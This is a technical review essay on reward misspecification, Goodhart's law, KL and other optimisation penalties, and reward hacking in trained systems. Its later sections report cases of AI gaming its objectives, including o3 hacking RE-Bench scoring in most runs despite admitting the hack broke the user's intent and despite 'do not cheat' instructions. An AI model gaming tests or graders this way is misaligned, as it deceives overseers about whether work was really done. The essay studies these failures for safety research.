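Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much a designer would have to tell an agent about the true reward. An *outcome* in their model is a complete history, such as every request, log and test result that a coding agent will ever receive. The true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on how the agent brought the outcome about. The designer fixes the proxy first. The agent then learns its environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

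The model compares the agent with two baselines. The first is an *uninformed policy*, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. V₀ is the highest expected true reward that such a policy can earn. The second is an agent that knows its environment perfectly but maximises an *uninformed reward*, which is unrelated to what the designer wants. The highest expected true reward from doing this is V̄, with standard deviation σ̄. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and V₀ is well above it, because an idle robot leaves a tolerable world as it is, while a very capable robot with an arbitrary goal changes it.

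A catastrophe here means an expected true reward below a threshold V†, which can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀, so the term covers outcomes of very different severity. If V† equals V₀, doing slightly worse than an idle machine counts as a catastrophe.

Their first theorem makes two assumptions about rewards. The rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and knowing what the environment makes attainable gives no information about which outcomes are good. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, the proxy must then carry at least

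D/p

bits of information about the true reward.

The factor D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses, the first with probability V† of heads and the second with probability V̄ + σ̄/2. It measures how much better the agent must do than it would by pursuing an arbitrary goal. D grows slowly as the second probability falls. With V† = 0.5, it is about 4 bits when that probability is 0.001 and about 9 bits when it is a millionth.

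An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about in a given environment, averaged over the possible environments, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If p is small, any single good outcome the designer names will probably be out of reach, so the proxy has to contain something like a list of alternatives, with roughly 1/p entries. With D at 4 bits, the bound is half a megabyte if p is one in a million and 500 gigabytes if p is one in a trillion.

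Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for a coding agent. One outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one outcome in a billion is safe, about 30 bits can single one out, even if writing it down takes a terabyte. D reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. They may be that rare among complete histories, since nearly all possible sequences of data are noise, but a short rule could exclude most of the noise.

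The second theorem allows for limited rules by dividing the outcomes into known groups, with the same reward throughout each group and independent rewards for different groups. The bound keeps its form, but p now refers to reaching any outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping needn't help, because a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome if each policy leads to exactly one outcome and the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

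This argument depends heavily on the all-or-nothing assumption. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the others. The probability that at least one is attainable is then 0.63, and with D at 4 bits, the bound falls from about 4 million bits to about 6. Real groups presumably lie between these extremes, and the theorem doesn't determine where. A low bound also doesn't prove that a short safe proxy exists.

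### If the premises are weaker

Assuming independent rewards makes the true reward as complicated as possible, because each outcome or group needs a separate judgement. If the true reward were instead a weighted sum of 100 known attributes, with 10 bits for each weight, 1,000 bits would specify it exactly, so a safe proxy would need no more than that. The claim that a safe proxy needs a prohibitive amount of information therefore does not hold in general. The school's problem does not depend on a complicated reward, because its true utility is simple and smooth, and omitting one term was enough to cause the problem.

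An agent that does not fully maximise its proxy may do no harm. If the school starts at x = 2 and stops anywhere before x = 8, true utility ends higher than it began, and Marklund and colleagues prove that restrained optimisation of a poor proxy can do better than V₀. Thin spikes also become likely only under strong optimisation. Suppose a spike has a billionth of the initial probability and a proxy value of 1, while all other states have a proxy value of 0.9. The Boltzmann optimiser makes the spike as likely as everything else combined at k = 207. If the spike were a thousand times thinner, this would happen at k = 276, so rarity gives little protection against a somewhat stronger optimiser.

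Many deployed systems are not explicit maximisers, because developers train them for a limited time and then freeze them. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

A designer who can change the objective along the way may not need the long list of alternatives, because they can wait to see which outcomes are within reach and judge only those. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a procedure that reaches the true optimum under additional smoothness and curvature assumptions. At each step, the proxy counts only the two attributes where extra resources would do the most and the least good, and the agent holds all the others constant.

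Suppose the school divides its ten hours among three subjects and true utility is the sum of the logarithms of the hours. Starting from (7, 2, 1), the agent averages the largest and smallest numbers, which gives (4, 2, 4). Repeating this gives (3, 3, 4). True utility rises from 2.64 to 3.47 and then 3.58, close to the maximum of 3.61.

Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, but people use proxies because they can't do that. The agent must also be able to hold attributes constant even if nobody is measuring them. Without a restriction of this kind, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designer's choice with the best worst case is to switch the agent off immediately, since it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Updating the objective helps only if the agent changes the world slowly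 enough for the designer to react.

### Whether learned rewards generalise well enough

A designer who learns a reward from human judgements doesn't have to list outcomes one by one, because each judgement in effect covers many similar outcomes. Rejecting one blackout also rules out millions like it, and approving a working power grid also approves many slightly different histories. If at least one of the approved histories is usually attainable, the second theorem's bound can be only a few bits.

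Research that Cross and colleagues cite suggests that learning also favours simple functions, and a spike at the worst possible state is not simple. They prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Image denoisers are a partial parallel, since training usually stops at a useful function even though the exact minimiser only copies.

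But simplicity can also favour the school's mistake. If tested and untested hours rose and fell together in all the examples people judged, ln x would fit the judgements about as well as ln x + ln y and would be simpler. What counts as simple also depends on the programming language, as it does for rewards inferred from behaviour, so Cross and colleagues note that simplicity alone cannot determine how likely a catastrophic proxy is.

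A proxy that generalises well on average can still have a bad maximum, because maximising it favours the outcomes it overrates most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

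If, for example, the true value and the error are independent and both standard Gaussian, a candidate with a measured score of 10 has an expected true value of 5. Each additional point of score still adds half a point of expected true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that extreme errors are much more common, a very high score may mostly reflect error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that over-optimisation remains benign if neither value nor error has a heavy tail, but can be harmful if the error does.

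A developer can estimate the errors of a learned reward by collecting more human judgements of the current policy's behaviour. That estimate might not hold for a much stronger optimiser, which may produce outcomes unlike any that people judged.

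## Constraints and penalties on what a policy may do

A proxy with a bad maximum can still be useful if something stops the agent before it gets there. Designers can forbid the bad behaviours they know about, but this works only if their list is complete. They can also penalise a policy for moving away from one they trust. This requires no list, but the protection it gives depends on how they measure distance and on how large the proxy's errors can be.

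### Forbidding known bad solutions

In *Unforeseen maximum*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the title phrase to mean a highest-scoring option that the designer never considered and that is bad by human standards.

In 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise how much it improves at compressing what it observes. He expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would score higher by building devices that encrypt long runs of regular data and then reveal the key, because each key suddenly makes a seemingly random stream compressible.

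*Edge instantiation* adds that such maxima usually lie at an extreme of the set of options. It credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximising some features of a solution tends to push its unconstrained features to extreme values. For example, a *linear programme* has a linear objective and linear constraints. If it has an optimum and its feasible set has corners, at least one corner is optimal.

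Suppose a school has ten hours a week to prepare pupils for an exam, and its funders reward only exam points.

| Activity | Exam points per hour | Learning per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising predicted answers | 6 | 0 |
| Repeating past papers | 5 | 1 |
| Practising guessing tricks | 4 | 0 |
| Teaching the subject | 3 | 3 |

Each corner of the feasible set devotes all ten hours to one activity. The optimum is memorising, which earns 60 points and produces no learning. If the funders ban memorising, the optimum moves to past papers, with 50 points and 10 units of learning. If they also ban past papers, it moves to guessing tricks, and learning drops back to zero. The school teaches the subject only if they ban guessing tricks too.

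A milder rule that allows up to two hours of memorising leads to a plan of two hours of memorising and eight of past papers. A rule that forbids only exactly ten hours of memorising achieves nothing, because 9.999 hours is still allowed, and it leaves the problem with no best plan.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how, when a penalty excludes the best option, the new best option may be the most similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. In a hypothetical example from *Edge instantiation*, an agent that has to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. When its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other agents that do the flooding. Scoring the outcome 1 if the cauldron has at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise doesn't help either, because the agent can still take extreme measures to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

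Bans work when there are few bad solutions and the designer knows them all. Three bans were enough for the school because it had only four activities. *Nearest unblocked strategy* makes the same point about noughts and crosses. Anyone can check all nine squares, so if a rule forbids playing in the centre, there is no overlooked square that plays the same strategic role. Chess is too large to check, but its objective needs no patches because the rules define exactly which final positions are wins. Problems arise when there are too many options to check and the objective leaves out part of what people value. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually patch any single failure once it is known, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

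One way to find them is to compare each newly trained policy with a reference policy, as the reward repair method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues does. Corrections to a few kinds of step may be enough. In four simulated tasks, the final policies all earned more true reward than the reference policy. After two corrections, the method was ahead of every alternative tested in three tasks and level with the best in the fourth. But the simulated judges based their preferences on the true reward, and outside a simulation an exploit might do harm before anyone could correct it.

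*Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. A trusted base policy serves as a graded list of this kind when the agent is penalised lightly for familiar behaviour and heavily for unfamiliar behaviour.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer. They then train a language model to score well on it, usually with a KL penalty for leaving the base policy. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the base policy's probability of answer y, π(y) the new policy's probability and r(y) the proxy reward. The objective is to maximise

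Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the second sum is the KL divergence and β is its price. To find the optimum, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π\*(y)).

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. With k = 1/β, it is the Boltzmann optimiser that caused the collision at the railway junction. A ceiling on the divergence gives the same formula, with β chosen so that the policy just meets the ceiling.

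An answer that the base policy never gives stays impossible. Every other answer stays possible, and as β falls, small differences in proxy reward matter more and more. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a convenient example with three answers:

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
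| Hack | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

Under the base policy, the proxy and the true value have a correlation of 0.88. The formula for π\* gives the following results:

| β | KL divergence | Chance of the hack | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
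| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Optimisation mainly replaces mediocre answers with good ones when the penalty is strong, but it replaces good answers with the hack when the penalty is weak. The best β is about 0.035, but finding it requires knowing the true values.

### Overoptimisation in language models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a similar rise and fall in language models of the GPT-3 series. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

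They then optimised a policy against each proxy in one of two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which samples n answers from the base policy and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. (A *nat* is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

If d is the square root of the divergence, the improvement in gold score followed these curves, where a and b are constants fitted to the data:

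Best-of-n: d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The best-of-n curve falls back to its starting level at four times the divergence at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training comparisons raised the gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

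Gao and colleagues used no explicit KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the gold score at a given divergence stayed the same but the proxy score rose, which widened the gap between them. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

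*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. Correcting a known flaw in how the objective treats answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. One possible explanation is that the policy switched to exploiting another flaw (the nearest unblocked strategy), but this result alone doesn't show that.

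The problem also occurs outside language models. MPPI, a robot planning method, samples many plans and is KL-regularised by construction. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies how such planners exploit rewards learned from human preferences. It lists measures that reduce overoptimisation, including combining several reward models and averaging their weights.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If the proxy's error were Gaussian and independent of the true reward, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so the error cannot have been both Gaussian and independent. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined what a KL penalty can guarantee for different kinds of error. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error.

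Their first theorem concerns any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. However large a mean one asks for, and however small a KL divergence one allows, some other distribution has that mean and stays within that divergence. The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t for some constant c, which raises the mean by roughly c or more. The cost is at most about

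(c/t) ln(1/Pr(X > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost tends to zero as t increases.

Suppose, for example, that Pr(X > t) = 1/t² for every t of at least 1. The probability of exceeding 1,000 is then 10⁻⁶. Raising it to 0.01 adds at least 10 to the mean and produces a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of exceeding 1,000,000 from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵ also adds at least 10 to the mean, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats.

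With this reward, Z is infinite for every β, so even with the penalty the objective has no upper bound and therefore no optimum. Successively better policies differ less and less from the base policy, but the outcomes they occasionally aim for become more and more extreme.

The second theorem shows that this can't happen with light tails. A limit on the divergence then limits the mean, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. For instance, if Pr(X > t) is e⁻ᵗ, adding 10 to the mean requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats. Stretching the whole distribution achieves this with the least divergence, and it leaves the typical outcome well below any distant threshold.

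The third theorem extends the first to language models. A language model adds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward in this RLHF setting depends only on the finished text. For any reweighting of finished texts, there is therefore a policy that produces it with no more KL divergence than the reweighting itself has.

If true utility is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with divergence close to zero. The second theorem implies that their true utility can barely exceed that of the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, though the term covers a complete lack of improvement as well as harm. They also stress that these are only one family of policies with high proxy reward, and training may end at others.

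The fourth theorem gives a favourable result. Kwa and colleagues claim that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the expected true utility of the penalised optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. The tails must be light enough for that optimum to exist. If the error has the tail e⁻ᵗ, for example, Z is already infinite at β = 1.

The condition that V and X be independent is harder to meet, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. They give an example in which V is standard Gaussian. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It is light-tailed and averages zero for every value of V. But the highest proxy scores nearly all come from the band with errors, so selecting for them can't push the average V beyond 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but direct calculation gives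 1.)

They also tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. The tests used 30,000 random token sequences and, for Starling, also 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly Gaussian, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. A directed search for high-reward texts found none that would allow catastrophic Goodhart at a small KL divergence. Producing the highest-reward text from the search 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

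These results suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, since the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. They also don't explain Gao's curves, because light-tailed, independent errors should not cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true utility, but they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

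El-Mhamdi and Hoang reached related conclusions for another kind of optimisation, which keeps only the top fraction of candidates by proxy score. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential with an average of 0.2. Keeping fewer than about 20% of the candidates then gives an average true value of 0.81, and stricter selection does not change it. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, the proxy and the true value become negatively correlated among the top candidates.

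Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are independent and have sufficiently heavy tails, the average true utility of the selected candidates returns to its level before selection as selection becomes more extreme. Mild selection can therefore help even when extreme selection is useless. The average can fall even further if the thickness of the error's tail depends on the true utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which average true utility falls without limit even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true utility.

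### Quantilizers and density ratios

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base policy's actions instead of taking the best one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so for any harm that is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. With q = 0.01, a disaster that the base policy causes once in a million tasks happens at most once in 10,000.

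This guarantee holds however wrong the proxy is, and whether or not its errors are independent of the true reward. However, the quantilizer can't reliably do anything the base policy hardly ever does. If the base policy finds a cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten million. The bound also has to apply to complete plans, because if an agent quantilizes ten successive decisions separately with q = 0.01, a particular sequence can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it is under the base policy.

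*Edge instantiation* points out that an agent that accepts any plan above some score may also accept flooding the workplace, and some other part of its search may then favour the flood. A quantilizer, by contrast, would choose the flood at most about 1/q times as often as the base policy does.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It can choose an answer only if that answer is among the n samples, so each answer is at most n times as likely as under the base policy. With n = 1,000, an answer with a base probability of one in a billion has a probability of at most one in a million. The KL divergence of best-of-1,000 is 5.9 nats, but another policy with the same divergence could give that answer about 31% of the time. The KL divergence alone therefore doesn't tightly limit how often a policy can give an extremely rare answer.

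### Chi-squared penalties

The *chi-squared divergence*,

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1,

lies between a KL penalty and a strict cap on the ratio of probabilities. Always giving an answer with base probability p costs ln(1/p) in KL divergence but 1/p − 1 in chi-squared divergence. For a one-in-a-billion answer, these are about 21 and a billion. If the answer becomes a thousand times rarer, the KL cost rises only to 28, while the chi-squared cost also grows a thousandfold.

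The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, gives a simple guarantee. Moving from the base policy to π can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². If that quantity is the proxy's error, it follows that true reward rises by at least

rise in proxy reward − (standard deviation of the error) × √χ².

The error must have finite variance under the base policy, but it need not be independent of the true reward. With a tail of 1/t³, the variance is 0.75, and raising the mean error by 10 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 133. The same increase can be achieved with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. With a tail of 1/t², the variance is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

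*Goodhart in the Planner* credits Huang and colleagues with showing that chi-squared penalties give guarantees that KL penalties can't. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study the *Rényi divergences*, a family that includes KL at order 1, a version of chi-squared at order 2 and the cap on probability ratios at infinite order. They prove that for any order above 1, limiting the divergence also limits the expected proxy reward when the reward's tail shrinks like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. Limiting KL doesn't do this if θ is below 1. Their theorem doesn't cover power-law tails such as 1/t².

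Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the training rewards heavy-tailed. They also tested attacks that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. In both settings, higher-order Rényi penalties limited extreme rewards better than a KL penalty did and brought the proxy and gold rewards into closer agreement. However, their theorem shows only that the proxy reward cannot grow without limit, which can hold even if the policy earns no more true reward.

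In the example with three answers, each of these methods raises the true value if the setting is right. A KL penalty raises it from 0.743 to at most about 0.86, a chi-squared ceiling of 0.96 raises it to 0.878, and a quantilizer with q = 0.51 raises it to 0.880. But with a KL ceiling of 3.91, a chi-squared ceiling of 49 or a quantilizer with q = 0.02, the policy produces the hack every time.

### Penalties on visit counts

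In a task with many steps, small changes in an agent's actions can lead to very different situations. Suppose the base policy takes an irreversible action with probability 0.0001 at each step, and a new policy takes it with probability 0.01. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is about 0.036 nats per step, but over 300 steps the base policy takes the action in 3% of runs and the new policy in 95%.

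Laidlaw and colleagues, who defined reward hacking in terms of correlation, therefore penalise differences in visit counts instead of differences in action probabilities. In this example, this penalty depends on how often the agent ends up in the irreversible state. But the designer has to estimate visit counts for both policies, which is harder than comparing their action probabilities.

Changing what the penalty compares doesn't change the weakness of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues note that their results also apply to a KL penalty on visit counts. A chi-squared penalty on visit counts avoids the problem if the rewards have finite variance, and it gives a guarantee that uses the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards. First, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1−r²) times a remainder that has a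 standard deviation of 1. Optimisation can raise the average of the remainder by at most √χ², so the rise in average true reward is at least

(rise in average proxy reward − √((1−r²) χ²)) / r,

provided that r is positive. If r = 0.88, χ² = 1 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward rises by at least 0.6 standard deviations. At χ² = 100, the same rise in the proxy guarantees nothing.

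All such penalties are limited by the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their reward repair did better than training on the original proxy under the best of several visit-count penalties based on the work of Laidlaw and colleagues. They attribute this partly to reference policies that weren't good enough for any of the penalties to work well, whereas repair needs the reference policy only as a useful comparison.

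### Bounded rewards

Limiting the reward also removes heavy tails. If rewards must lie between 0 and 100, a policy with divergence D can raise the average reward by at most 100√(D/2). When D is 0.00015 nats, this limit is less than 0.9, so the earlier gain of 10 is no longer possible.

However, clipping rewards can remove important information about their size. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipping can give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward, so the agent has no more incentive to avoid the ruinous one. Clipping does less harm when the original numbers aren't the true reward, as in Atari games, where researchers routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1.

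If the designer bounds the average reward instead of each individual reward, a policy can still get close to the maximum by making extreme outcomes slightly more likely. Reducing the KL divergence towards zero then improves the objective, and true utility returns to the base level.

Even a bound on each individual reward limits only the size of the errors. In the example with three answers, every proxy reward lies between 0.48 and 0.64, and the hack still has the highest reward.

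### Moderate optimisation

Marklund and colleagues prove a general result in favour of restraint, which they call *Goldilocks' law*. Their base policy picks at random among the best uninformed policies, which have an expected true reward of V₀. The agent maximises λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from this base policy, so λ corresponds to 1/β. For any positive limit on the bits of information the designer may convey, there is some proxy within that limit and some positive λ for which the agent does better than V₀.

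The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes. It also requires some chance that the best uninformed policies, which look equally good in advance, turn out to perform differently. Otherwise a small preference among them could not improve performance.

When λ is small, the true reward changes by about λ times the covariance of the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, so weak optimisation helps whenever the two are positively correlated. In the example with three answers, the covariance is about 0.0097. At β = 0.1 (λ = 10), the predicted gain in true reward is 0.097 and the actual gain is 0.081. At β = 0.005 (λ = 200), the predicted gain is 1.9, but the true reward falls by 0.19.

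Goldilocks' law guarantees that a useful combination of proxy and λ exists, but it gives no method for finding one and no lower bound on the improvement. Marklund and colleagues also point out that limiting an agent's capabilities limits the value it can produce.

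## What trained systems do with the solutions left open to them

A proxy with a bad maximum does no harm if training never comes near it, and training often ends elsewhere, as with image generators that produce new pictures. But a system can go wrong without reaching an optimum if it finds a bad solution that scores better than the good ones it has tried.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

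*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that trained models almost never optimise the objective their developers specified. It compares four functions by the loss each would have in use rather than on the training data. The losses in this table are made up for illustration.

| Function | Loss in use | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all functions | 1.0 | |
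| Best that the network can represent | 1.2 | Approximation error, 0.2 |
| Best fit to the training data | 1.5 | Estimation error, 0.3 |
| What training produces | 1.4 | Optimisation error, −0.1 |

The approximation error arises because a finite network can't represent every function. The estimation error arises because the training data are a finite and often biased sample, and the optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best fit. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three can be negative. This is true of the first two, but the optimisation error can be negative because the function that best fits the training data may not perform best in use. An image generator whose training stops before it starts to copy its training images probably has a negative optimisation error.

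A system that misses the optimum can also develop new faults. A network that learns to recognise insects from nature photographs may associate them with leaves and fail to recognise them against other backgrounds. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a pneumonia detector that picked out scans from hospitals with many pneumonia cases and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, though the fault lay more in the sample of scans than in the objective.

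Maier and colleagues still expect strong optimisation to end badly. Developers can't state their intentions exactly, and training doesn't exactly satisfy what they do state, so some gap always remains. Nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will turn that gap into harm, so Maier and colleagues call for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. Their argument is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that severe failure is plausibly the default, as they also claim. Whether it is depends on how large the proxy's errors can get and how they relate to the true reward, which researchers have measured for only a few reward models.

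Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network, making the computations that led to the reward more likely to happen again. The network doesn't have to represent reward for this to work, let alone pursue it. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an agent each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The adjustments strengthen habits such as grasping rubbish that comes into view. Seizing the button would earn more reward, but if the agent never does that in training, the algorithm doesn't reinforce it.

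The argument is strongest for rare exploits. If a policy tries an exploit once in a billion attempts, the chance that it will come up at all in 100,000 attempts is about 1 in 10,000. If the policy tries it once in a hundred attempts, it will come up about a thousand times, and each success makes the policy more likely to try it again. Many exploits are probably of the second kind for a language model, because its training text contains many descriptions of how people cheat on tests.

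A system can also hack reward without pursuing it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models receive no reward for their scores in its tests. When they cheat there, they are presumably repeating habits that earned reward in training. This fits Turner's account, but the habit is harmful whether or not the model seeks reward.

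Some evidence suggests that training can do more than instil habits. Rogero reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on claims about what users, developers and the grading algorithm prefer. When these preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader's, and did so more at later stages of its training. Its behaviour evidently depended on what it had learned about the grader, so it was more than a fixed habit, but this does not prove that reward is the model's goal.

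### Early cases

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Their search repeatedly varied the best circuits and kept the improvements. Some high-scoring circuits picked up and amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating their own signal. Bird and Layzell had meant to search over circuits alone, but the scores also depended on the room each circuit was in.

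*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment that evolved a controller for landing aircraft. An overflow error made the simulator treat an extremely large force as zero, and the search got a perfect score by applying such a force. Newton's formula can be exploited in a similar way because it underestimates the resistance of a finely ridged disc.

In the other two well-known cases, the simulator worked properly and the flaw was in the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 examples of systems that satisfied an objective as written without achieving its purpose. In one, an agent was supposed to win a boat race, but its designers also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to circle through the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing.

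Intermediate rewards can be designed to avoid this effect. If the designer assigns a number to each position and rewards only changes in that number, a lap that returns to its starting point earns nothing (ignoring discounting). Adding such a reward, called *potential-based*, doesn't change which policy is best. A fixed bonus for each block can. If finishing were worth 100 points and each lap 10, an agent with enough time would score more by circling.

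In the other case, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the brick. The arm flipped the red brick over. If the bricks are the same size, this raises the face one brick above the table, the same height as stacking would. The two solutions score about the same, but the flip is much easier to learn. Training can therefore produce a degenerate solution that scores no higher than the intended one, if it reaches the degenerate solution first.

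Krakovna and colleagues warn that a good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a worse one would miss. In experiments published in 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this by varying the size of the agent's network and the length of its training, among other things. Reward hacking appeared in five of nine settings, sometimes abruptly. When the reward was average speed in traffic, a small network let its car merge onto the motorway, but a larger one used its car to block the slip road. Tests on a weaker agent would have given little warning in cases like this.

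### Language models on coding and research tasks

Developers now train language models to carry out long tasks with software tools, often using an automatic test to check whether the result is correct. Passing the test is a proxy for writing working software, and the model may be able to read the test, change it, or write a program that works only for the cases it covers.

METR tested an early version of o3 and found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST task collection and about 30% of runs on another, RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the entire scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the model acted through different software.

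Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of these cases. After o3 had produced one plan to hack a task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Warnings also had little effect. Rogero reproduces METR's results on one task, with 20 runs for each wording:

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
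| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help medical researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, the difference between 80% and 70% could easily be chance. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, an even smaller study done as a one-week course project, suggests that the wording can matter. o3 hacked in all ten runs at first, but in only three of ten when given a more situational instruction.

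Zhong and colleagues designed tasks on which cheating is easy to recognise. They took 103 programming problems and 349 software repairs from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require the answer 3 where the specification implies 2. They told the models to follow the specification and to stop if the tests were wrong, so a model could pass the tests only by violating its instructions.

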